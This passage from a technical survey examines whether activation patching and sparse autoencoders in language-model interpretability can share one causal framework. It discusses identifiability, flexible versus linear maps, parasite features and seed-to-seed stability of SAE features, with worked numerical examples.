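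The resulting advice on which units to try is more useful than a shared vocabulary, but it comes from weighing published studies rather than from the definition of mediation. The definition of the indirect effect applies equally to a random direction and an SAE latent, and it does not involve sparsity or reconstruction. Mediation therefore defines patching, but SAEs remain outside the framework as a way to find candidate units. The claim of unity was always limited to interventions. The preprint by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) called mediation "a unified framework for performing counterfactual interventions", and the journal version dropped the word "unified".

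### Stages of one workflow

Cirillo and colleagues, who hold the complementary-stages view, accept this division of labour. In this view, researchers first divide a hidden vector into candidate features, then describe what each one responds to, then intervene to check whether the network uses it.

An example in the survey shows why it can help to divide a network into parts before forming a hypothesis. Researchers first proposed that a network trained on the board game Othello represents each square as black or white. Later work found that it represents squares as "mine" or "my opponent's", so its description of the board flips with every turn. A method that tests only the hypotheses people already have can miss such a scheme.

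The view explains why so many studies use both methods, but it helps little when the stages give conflicting results. Suppose swapping a latent labeled "female names" leaves the logit difference unchanged. The label may be wrong, the network may not use that direction, or a backup head may have compensated, and the failed check does not show which.

The order of the stages isn't fixed either. Mueller and colleagues recommend intervening on whole layers to narrow the search for finer units. A researcher who follows this advice patches first, to decide where an SAE is worth training, and patches again afterwards. The view therefore describes good practice and is compatible with every framework discussed here, including those that make stronger claims.

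### Which concepts the activations can reveal

Causal representation learning is the study of which variables can be recovered from the available data. Researchers usually suppose that human-interpretable variables, such as topic and sentiment, produced the observations through an unknown function. They then look for assumptions under which they can recover those variables up to reordering and rescaling.

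Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this approach to language models. They sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- An association: does a hidden vector predict whether the model refuses?
- An intervention: does replacing the vector change how often it refuses?
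- A counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, what change to the vector would have made it refuse?

Evidence for one kind of claim does not support claims further down this list. Joshi and colleagues count SAE training as evidence of association, since it yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the data, and circuit discovery by ablation as evidence from intervention. They argue that researchers often interpret both as if they established the third kind of claim.

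They also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a specified edit on a specified prompt. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one vector the second time, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Counterfactuals about concepts are hard to verify, such as what the model would have done if its hidden vector had represented the request as harmless. Nobody knows in advance which edit matches that description, and patching alone can't identify it.

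No method can separate sentiment from topic using data in which the two always change together. Suppose directions a and b are perpendicular, have length one and always appear together with the same strength t, contributing t(a + b) to the hidden vector. An SAE could represent them with two latents, whose activities sum to 2t, or with one latent in the direction (a + b)/√2, whose activity is about 1.41t. The sparsity penalty favours the single latent because its total activity is lower.

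Suppose the later layers use only a. An interchange intervention on the merged latent then changes the output exactly as changing a alone would, so the result doesn't show that b is there. A researcher could find out by moving the vector along b and seeing no effect, but she would have to think of trying b, and the edited vector would be unlike any that an ordinary input produces.

In Joshi and colleagues' framework, a set of explanations fits the available evidence equally well, and new kinds of interaction can shrink that set. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. Both methods have a role in this problem, since an SAE provides a candidate decomposition based on ordinary inputs, and interventions can rule out some of its rivals. Changing the training data can also help, as in sparse shift autoencoders,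 which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. But the framework doesn't guarantee that a given SAE meets the assumptions.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make a more specific proposal about what a model's vectors contain. They treat text as the product of discrete concepts and prove that, under three conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · (log-probabilities of every value of every concept, given the context x) + b.

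Here A is an unknown matrix, b is a constant, and f(x) is the vector that the model multiplies by each token's weights to get the logits. The conditions are that the tokens' weight vectors vary enough to span the space, that the context almost completely determines the concepts, and that the next token alone changes the odds of the concepts only slightly. Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild, but the one on context is hard to meet near the start of a text, where an opening word such as "The" leaves both tense and topic open.

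Because of the theorem, Liu and colleagues impose sparsity on the probabilities of concept values instead of their logs. An SAE treats an entry of 0 as the absence of a feature, but a log-probability of 0 means that the concept value is certain, and an unlikely value with a probability of 0.01 has a log of about −4.6. Without some such constraint, recovering the concepts is ambiguous, because many combinations of a matrix and a set of components produce the same vectors.

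If the theorem holds, the natural unit to patch is the whole group of components for one concept, whereas an ordinary SAE experiment often changes only one latent. The probabilities of a concept's possible values must sum to one, so a patch that raises "past tense" from 0.1 to 0.9 must also lower the probabilities of the alternatives.

At this last vector the size of a patch's effect is easy to predict. With g(token) for a token's weight vector, adding δ times a column a of A changes the logit difference by

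δ a · (g("Mary") − g("John")).

But the same formula works for any direction, including an SAE latent's, so it is no reason to prefer Liu and colleagues' components. The theorem also doesn't apply to most patching experiments, because they intervene earlier in the network, where many non-linear steps remain.

Liu and colleagues report advantages over SAEs in probing tests and on 113 downstream datasets. The probing tests measure how well components match known concepts, which is evidence of association on Pearl's ladder of causation.

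### Decomposition without an intervention

The feature-decomposition view has its most general mathematical statement in Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its central object is the encoder and decoder of an SAE, except that the target vector x_r may differ from the input x_p. Training minimises the average of

‖x_r − W_D σ(W_E x_p)‖²,

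where σ sets most entries of the code to zero. Some versions add a further penalty. If the input and target are the same vector, the method is an SAE. If the input enters an MLP block and the target is what comes out, it is a transcoder. A crosscoder joins vectors from several sources, such as different layers, and reconstructs them together.

This framework unifies SAEs and their relatives, since a theorem about the general loss applies to all of them. It does not cover patching, because its definition includes no intervention and no measure of the model's output.

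The theory assumes that each hidden vector is a sum of true feature directions with non-negative strengths. An ideal interchange intervention on one feature would then work like a patch on an SAE latent, with the true direction and strength in place of the learned ones. The decomposition therefore specifies what to change, but not how far the output moves. That depends on the later layers, which the theory does not model. Transcoders come closest to filling this gap because they are trained to predict one MLP block's output from its input. But they are trained on ordinary inputs, so they may predict the block's response to a patched input poorly.

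The theory shows precisely how SAE training leaves out a feature's effect on the model's output. Tang and colleagues show that when features are rare enough, the loss is close to a weighted sum of separate errors, one per feature. A feature's weight is the probability that it occurs alone, multiplied by its mean squared strength when present. If one feature occurs alone on 1% of tokens with a mean square of 4, its weight is 0.04. If another occurs alone on 0.01% of tokens with a mean square of 1, its weight is 0.0001. The second feature's error therefore has 1/400 the weight of the first's, whatever effect either feature has on the output.

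Tang and colleagues also give a small example of how training can stall, with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. Latent 1 has activity 1 for either feature and decodes to (½, ½), while latent 2 never activates. Small changes to only the encoder or only the decoder do not reduce the loss, although a better solution exists.

Patching reveals this failure. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, latent 1 is 1 in both cases, so swapping it changes nothing, whereas swapping the whole hidden vector would have replaced one feature with the other. The loss in this example is 1, which would also reveal a problem. But in an SAE with tens of thousands of latents and some error on every input, the overall loss doesn't show which latent is at fault, whereas a patch tests a particular one. The theory also shows that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true features,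 in which case the loss doesn't reveal the problem.

### Fillers and roles

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that a single hypothesis about the structure of hidden vectors explains why SAEs, activation patching, and linear probes work. They argue that it also explains additive analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen".

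The hypothesis uses tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s. If a sentence's vector were just the sum of its word vectors, "the linguist will see the chef" and "the chef will see the linguist" would get the same vector. A tensor product representation distinguishes them by binding each word, called a filler, to a position in the sentence, called a role. The product of a filler vector f and a role vector r is a table whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

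For a small example, let "linguist" be (1, 0) and "chef" be (0, 1), let subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1), and ignore the verb:

| Sentence | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The linguist will see the chef | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The chef will see the linguist | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The first column holds the subject, which is (1, 0) for "linguist" in the first sentence and (0, 1) for "chef" in the second. Zhang and McCoy propose that a network's hidden vector is a linear transformation W of such a table, plus a constant.

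They fitted this model to 29,645 sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", using five verbs and 77 occupations as subjects and objects. It accounted for at least 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and 64% to 74% in three language models.

To build an SAE from the fitted model, Zhang and McCoy assign one latent to each filler-role pair, such as "chef as subject". The encoder reverses W, reads off the role and compares the result with the filler. The decoder is the encoder's pseudoinverse. If the encoder's rows are linearly independent, each row is perpendicular to every decoder direction except its own, which is the condition for reading and writing latents consistently. The construction can meet this condition because the data contain only 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 pairs, so the latents do not outnumber the dimensions, unlike in a typical trained SAE.

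The constructed SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, with an average R² of 0.96. Zhang and McCoy also measured how often a latent was more active on a sentence containing its concept than on one without it. The constructed SAEs scored between 94.9% and nearly 100%, while SAEs trained without labels scored between 72.5% and 97.9%. The 72.5% came from a model on which the constructed SAE scored 99.8%. These results show that a network with the form of an SAE can represent these concepts, but not that ordinary SAE training finds them.

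For patching, they used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", with "linguist" in place of "actor" in the source. If the hypothesis is right, the two hidden vectors should differ by

W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject),

where ⊗ is the product of filler and role. A researcher can then compute one vector from the other without running the model on both prompts. Zhang and McCoy compared patches of this kind with standard ones at every layer and token position. The measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

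The constructed vectors reproduce the effects of the patches. A high correlation alone might not show this if most positions have no effect under either method, but in OLMo-2-13B the average absolute difference in effect was also only 0.00098 over 14 positions. Even if all the disagreement fell on one position in each layer, the average difference there would be under 0.014.

A plain list of 159 unrelated directions would predict the same kind of difference as the one they reproduce. These prompts change only the subject, so the prediction needs only one direction for "linguist as subject" and another for "actor as subject". The filler-role hypothesis adds that "linguist" contributes the same filler vector whether it is the subject or the object, and swapping subjects can't test that. The probes are better evidence because Zhang and McCoy built them for different roles from shared filler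 vectors. So is an exploratory experiment in which the fitted model extended to filler-role pairs absent from its training data.

This account comes closer than the others to deriving both methods from one equation. But the researchers specified the roles by hand and used fixed sentence templates, so the experiments did not require discovering unknown features, which is what SAEs are meant to do. The equation also predicts only the replacement vector, so finding the patch's effect on the output still requires running the rest of the network.

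### Separate assumptions within one framework

The methods rest on different assumptions, which could be a reason to reject any common framework. *Position*, Lin and Liu's audit of causal claims, lists assumptions for each method separately. An SAE's latents must recover the network's true feature directions, must not divide into simpler parts, must each stand for a single concept, and must together capture every causally relevant feature. For DAS, the match between subspace and variable must survive interventions, and training must have found a genuine match rather than an artefact of optimisation.

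Lin and Liu argue that the usual scores do not test these assumptions. For instance, steering with a latent can show that the latent affects the output without showing that it is a basic unit. They checked ten papers and found no section dedicated to such assumptions. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found none, but its coders saw only abstracts and publication details, so it can't establish what the main texts contain.

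Lin and Liu ask researchers to state the assumptions behind each claim, but not to adopt one causal framework. They take this norm from econometrics, where methods with quite different assumptions can still share a theory. Instrumental variables and regression discontinuities, for example, both estimate causal effects, and one theory defines those effects.

Patching and SAEs are harder to cover with one framework because patching estimates an effect, while an SAE estimates a set of directions. Structural equation models in statistics are a closer precedent. One part of such a model links unobserved variables to measurements, and another links the unobserved variables to each other. Each part has its own assumptions, and a claim about how the unobserved variables affect one another depends on both sets.

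The claim that a model answers "Mary" because a certain latent represents John as the giver also depends on several assumptions. The latent must represent this fact, swapping it must change nothing else of importance, the swap must not activate a dormant circuit, and the logit difference must capture the behaviour. If the latent represents something else, the measured effect is still correct but the explanation is wrong. These separate assumptions are a reason not to treat activation patching and sparse autoencoders as one method, but they are not a reason to reject a framework that accounts for each assumption.

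The two lists of assumptions overlap in one respect. Patching assumes that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, and SAEs assume that the latents capture all the causally relevant features. When the components are latents, anything important in the reconstruction error violates both assumptions. A researcher can check for this by swapping only the error between the two runs. If the logit difference changes, the latents have left out something that the answer depends on.

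## What proofs and repeated training runs show about uniqueness

Two different causal models may match a network equally well on every intervention that anyone has tried. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even with one network and one algorithm, their variables can be paired in several ways. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, if a network carries a name unchanged from layer 5 to layer 8, a researcher can match the algorithm's name variable at any of the four layers. But other differences change the explanation, and both patching and SAEs leave many of them unresolved.

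### Flexible maps can match any algorithm

DAS only allows rotations of the hidden vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, asks what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that some such map then makes any algorithm match any network under every interchange intervention, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
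- No two inputs produce the same hidden vector at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output results from at least one hidden vector.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for every variable in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These are weak assumptions for a language model. For example, the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights if one ignores rounding.

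A finite example shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose there are 100 inputs, and the map gives the hidden vector of input i two coordinates, both equal to i. A patch copies the first coordinate from the source, so base 7 and source 42 give the pair (42, 7). No input produces this pair in an ordinary run, so whoever builds the map can assign it to any unused hidden vector, including one from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, the network's ordinary behaviour fixes only the 100 in which base and source are the same input. Those 100 are the reason for the fifth assumption. The builder can fill in the other 9,900 from a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the network contributes little beyond a distinct label for each input.

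Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using reversible neural networks, on a task like the apple prompt. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In untrained models with random weights, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. The lookup table suggests how a network that can't do the task can still get a perfect score. The base and source are almost always different inputs, so the score hardly depends on what the network does without an intervention.

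In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on a version of the earlier task with two pairs of shapes. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the separate results for the two pairs are no longer easy to find there. With flexible maps, accuracy did not fall at that layer. A claim about where the network stores a variable can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows. The theorem covers any algorithm, but this was harder to achieve in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the trained maps were too small.

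Testing on held-out data can reveal that a flexible map has memorised its training data, but only if the test data differs from it in whatever the map could have memorised. The flexible maps failed, as a lookup table would, on test sentences whose names did not appear in training, but they generalised to held-out sentences with familiar names.

### What justifies a restriction to linear maps

If unrestricted maps prove nothing, researchers have to restrict them, and most choose linear maps. The Pythia experiments give this choice some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly along with the model's own accuracy, while the most flexible maps scored close to 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they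 may learn part of the task too.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the restriction part of its definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. An example in the paper that shows how much the class matters again uses the algorithm that compares two pairs of inputs. The circuit has two intermediate parts. One computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and passes it to the output. The other computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its result.

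A bijective translation still turns this circuit into the algorithm. The idle part becomes the algorithm's variable for the first pair. To set that variable to "no match", a researcher fixes the idle part and rewires the other part to output whether the second pair differs. Every prediction is correct, although the circuit never uses the comparison that is a cause in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to call this an implementation.

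One argument they discuss for linear maps is that information a linear map can read is probably easy for the rest of the system to use. In a transformer, attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying their input by a weight matrix. They also list many studies that found variables with linear methods, and in 2025 they knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear map. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who search only with linear maps will find only linear variables. Neuroscientists have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too restrictive.

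Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that the right class depends on what the explanation is for, and they recommend studying how to choose it through generalisation and prediction. Linearity is then an empirical assumption about how networks store information, and causal abstraction itself does not impose it.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a linear map can find a variable that the network does not have. *Parasite Features* adds one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron holds −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no later component reads it.

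An example with invented numbers shows what a patch can do with this neuron. Suppose the first coordinate is the idle neuron and the second is the direction that controls the verb, with positive values producing a plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so both continue with "is". Suppose we then patch along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with the man's sentence as base and the woman's as source. The source minus the base is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to the base gives (0, 0.5), which changes the verb to "are".

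The patch has picked up a difference from the idle neuron and written part of it into the number direction, so the experiment wrongly appears to have found a feature that turns feminine subjects into plural verbs. The patch reads and writes along the same direction, so it meets the condition that many SAE latents fail.

The general theorem is that if one direction separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction controls the output, some invertible linear map combines them into what appears to be a causal variable. This holds even when the two directions are perpendicular and concern unrelated concepts. Under stricter assumptions, the result also holds for rotations.

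The gender feature is not a serious proposal, but *Parasite Features* found a similar match for a variable that researchers had proposed. The variable records whether the ones digits sum to more than 9, as they do when Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64. Swapping in its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the coordinates succeeded.

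Removing those two dimensions from the model lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need the plane in which the patch works so well, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The geometry also supports this conclusion. Within the plane, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answers, whereas the corresponding directions for ordinary number agreement lined up.

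A parasite feature can also be the only match a search finds, so uniqueness would not rule it out. The ablation and the plot of the plane are more informative here, and neither is part of the definition of causal abstraction.

### Inputs that never differ, and causes that cover for each other

More than one explanation can fit a model even when the map between them isn't flexible. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A simpler model in which the output depends on the other input still counts as a causal abstraction under the post's definition, which requires only that each intervention on the simpler model have some counterpart in the original. If the original is later run with unequal inputs, the simpler model makes wrong predictions.

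One commenter replied that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, because for any abstraction that works on a given set of inputs, one can construct a network that behaves identically on that set but differently on another input. The author agreed but considered this a separate point, arguing that an explanation that names the wrong input is wrong about the mechanism even if the two inputs are always equal in practice. Another commenter proposed adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The author answered that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good one.

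A patching experiment can settle this case by changing only the idle input's value, which leaves the output unchanged. No permitted input produces the patched state, so the experiment trades some realism for the answer. The same tradeoff came up with sentiment and topic, which SAE training can't separate if they always change together.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, raises a different objection, that counterfactual tests miss causes that are each sufficient alone. A researcher who spoils attention heads one at a time can't distinguish a network in which neither of two heads matters from one in which either is enough. Denoising can tell them apart, and so can spoiling both heads at once, which causal abstraction permits. But even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs to test.

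### Why a stable dictionary can leave the codes open

An SAE involves no algorithm, but it has its own uniqueness problems, one with the dictionary (the list of the latents' directions) and one with the code that the encoder assigns to each hidden vector.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study both parts for TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest entries of the code and set the rest to zero instead of penalising the sum of the entries. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

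They prove that some dictionaries leave the codes undetermined. A small version of their construction has four directions in a plane, with two latents allowed to be active at once:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ ≈ (0.89, 0.45), d₄ ≈ (0.45, 0.89).

The vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂ and also about 0.75 d₃ + 0.75 d₄. Both codes have two active latents and no error, so they have the same TopK training loss. The theorem shows that for any continuous encoder with such a dictionary, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. A penalty on the sum of the entries would favor the second code, whose entries sum to about 1.5 rather than 2.

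Which latents the encoder uses can change the result of patching. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, swapping latent 1 changes the vector to (0, 1) if the encoder uses latents 1 and 2. If it always uses latents 3 and 4, latent 1 is zero in both runs and the same swap does nothing. Two researchers with identical dictionaries but different encoders could therefore report different effects for the same latent.

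The theorem concerns dictionaries built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that trained SAEs have this defect. It does show that finding the same dictionary twice is insufficient evidence of finding the same codes. Nelson and colleagues then give conditions that restore identifiability. The main one limits how much the dictionary D can stretch or shrink a code c:

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖².

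This inequality has to hold whenever the non-zero entries of c all belong to latents that are active in at least one of two codes that the SAE actually produces. The condition covers pairs of codes because the difference between two codes can have non-zero entries for the active latents of both. If the SAE in the example used latents 1 and 2 on some inputs and 3 and 4 on others, the difference between the two codes for (1, 1) would be (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75). Its squared length is about 3.1, but it decodes to zero, so no δ below 1 satisfies the inequality.

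The other conditions concern reconstruction and the variety of the data:

- Reconstruction error is low on essentially every input.
- No two latents always occur together, and each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share.
- Whenever a set of latents is active, their strengths vary freely enough to fill out a region, with no fixed relation between them.

Under these conditions, any two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The first published version of the proof used a condition on strengths that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the mistake after the paper was accepted, when they worked with an AI system to formalise the argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They replaced the condition with the version above.

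Identifiability in this sense means that training is repeatable. Nelson and colleagues don't claim that a repeatable SAE has found the network's true features, or that its codes are still determined on inputs unlike its training data.

They tested several changes to TopK on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions and on hidden vectors from Pythia-160M. The first change allows negative entries in the code, the second adds a penalty for violating the inequality, and the third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched latents from two runs, ignoring sign, where 1 means the same direction. Code overlap is the share of latents active in at least one run that are active in both.

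| SAE | Synthetic data: dictionary similarity | Synthetic data: code overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M: code overlap | Pythia-160M: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative entries | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

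The full method is almost perfectly repeatable on synthetic data, but on Pythia-160M it has the best reconstruction and the worst repeatability. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure fails to reach the best solution on real hidden vectors. The best code overlap on Pythia is 0.631, which means that about 31 of the 40 latents active on a typical token agree between runs, compared with about 23 for ordinary TopK.

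### What changes when only the random seed changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the most direct test of repeatability. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

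Latents have no natural order, so the Hungarian algorithm paired them across the two SAEs by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. It ran once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

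A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, but it is still loose for patching. If two directions have a similarity of 0.7, an edit of length 1 along one moves the hidden vector by 0.7 along the other and by 0.71 at right angles to it. Two "shared" latents can therefore have quite different effects on the output.

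As more runs were added, the share of latents with a counterpart in another run rose slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it identified the passages where the latent was active. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents shared across more seeds had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

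Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or more active entries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE loss, which has many local optima. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide the space of hidden vectors, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They match dictionaries in much the same way but report the average similarity, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs scored 0.80 on a language model's hidden vectors and about 0.97 on small synthetic problems. They argue that researchers should report this score routinely, partly because anyone who labels an inconsistent SAE's latents has to relabel them after retraining.

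The 0.80 doesn't contradict the 42%, because the first is an average, the second is the share of latents above a threshold, and they come from different SAEs. An average of 0.80 is also compatible with substantially different codes. In the table, ordinary TopK on Pythia-160M had a dictionary similarity of 0.813 but a code overlap of only 0.398.

The papers disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among ReLU SAEs, trained with the penalty described earlier, than among TopK SAEs. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, and the ReLU SAE scored 0.63. That test set the TopK SAE's number of latents and number of active entries to the correct values, which nobody knows for a language model.

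Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If no two codes with at most k active latents decode to the same vector, then given exact reconstruction and enough varied data, only one dictionary fits, apart from order and scale. They argue that TopK training encourages such codes to decode to different vectors because it pushes the encoder to recover any code from its decoded vector.

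But even zero reconstruction error doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example with three directions showed. The four directions in the plane also allow perfect reconstruction but fail the condition.

The amount of data that the theorem uses is also enormous. For k active latents out of d, it guarantees uniqueness from a suitable set of

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from d)²

codes. The synthetic test had 16 latents with 3 active, which gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes, against 50,000 training examples. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the formula gives more than 10¹⁹⁴. Fewer codes may be enough, and the synthetic results suggest that they often are, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

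Even if every seed gave the same result, the features would still depend partly on the size of the dictionary, which repeated runs at one size can't reveal. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a second SAE can break the latents of a first into more specific parts. A single latent in a small SAE may also correspond to several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

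Splitting can make a general latent unreliable. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words starting with L that may not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent activates instead. A researcher who swapped the general latent on that word would find no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the network ignores first letters.

### Whether each method supplies the constraint that the other lacks

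Patching needs a restriction on the map, and SAEs need a way to choose between dictionaries. An appealing proposal is to combine the methods, using sparsity to restrict the map and interventions to choose among the sparse dictionaries.

The first half of the proposal is partly right. An SAE finishes training before anyone writes down an algorithm, so its latents can't contain the algorithm's answers the way the lookup table does. But a researcher still has some freedom to fit the algorithm when selecting latents to match a variable. An SAE with 32,768 latents has more than 536 million pairs to choose from, so a few may match on the test sentences by luck. The selected latents therefore need the same check on new names or new kinds of input as a flexible map does.

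Sparsity may not exclude parasite features either. *Parasite Features* speculates that an SAE could merge two directions into one latent, one that separates inputs and one that controls outputs. If the two tend to occur together in the data, the sparsity penalty would favour merging them, as it favoured merging sentiment and topic. The paper does not test this on SAEs.

Interventions alone can't single out one set of latents, because the later layers receive only the hidden vector, not the code. In the example with four directions, suppose that the logit difference depends only on the first coordinate. Raising latents 1 to 4 by one unit each then changes it by 1, 0, 0.89 and 0.45. A researcher who wants latents with separate effects will prefer d₁ and d₂. Yet any edit made with d₁ and d₂ is also a combination of edits along d₃ and d₄, and both descriptions predict the same output. The researcher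 can use the interventions to choose between the pairs only by adding a standard, such as that each latent should influence as few behaviours as possible.

In tests by Nelson and colleagues, the SAE with the most repeatable dictionary and codes did not perform best under intervention. They set chosen latents to zero in their Pythia-160M SAEs and measured the effect on classifiers trained to detect particular concepts. Ordinary TopK scored highest at removing a misleading association, with 0.381 against 0.330 for the most repeatable version. The most repeatable version came last at removing one concept while leaving the others alone, with 0.031 against 0.043 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues note that zeroing may suit TopK better, because in an SAE with negative entries zero doesn't clearly mean that a concept is absent. The tests also measured effects on classifiers, so they provide little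 evidence about which latents the language model itself uses.

The proposal is more promising for groups of latents. Latents 1 and 2 span the same plane as latents 3 and 4. Swapping both members of either pair replaces everything in that plane, so the result is the same whichever pair the encoder uses. This fits the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues, in which the group attached to a concept is fixed while the coordinates inside it can change. Two SAEs could differ in most individual latents and still share the subspaces that matter for a behaviour. Paulo and Belrose matched latents one to one, so their 42% doesn't show how often this happens.

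A proof of the full proposal would start with several equally sparse and accurate SAEs and show that a feasible set of interventions eliminates all but one, up to harmless changes. Nelson and colleagues' theorem uses no interventions, and its conditions already leave only one solution in the limit of perfect reconstruction. Zaghw and colleagues' theorem starts from an exact causal abstraction with the groups already given. Neither theorem covers the case researchers face, in which the reconstruction is imperfect, the groups are unknown and the algorithm is a guess.

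## Experiments in which the right features are known

Researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the true features of a language model, because they train the SAE to find those features in the first place. So they also study settings where they chose the features themselves or can label every input. There they can check separately whether a latent points in the direction of a true feature and whether changing the latent affects the output as changing the feature would. For a common framework to yield predictions, a researcher who has found the right direction should be able to predict what a patch along it will do.

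### Right direction, no effect

Mohamed Bal's audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a small network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues studied. The network is trained to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs, and the training loss gives each feature 0.9 times the weight of the one before it. The trained network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's hidden vectors and audited two of them, one with 4 active latents per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

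For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction, ignoring sign. A similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a match. Two interventions then tested each pair:

- For ablation, the input contains only the feature in question. Bal set the latent to zero, decoded the result and passed it through the network's output stage.
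- For steering, the feature is absent, and Bal set the latent to a fixed value.

Each test gives a specificity score, which is the change in the target feature's output divided by the average absolute change in the other features' outputs. A score near 1 means the intervention affected the target feature about as much as it affected the others on average.

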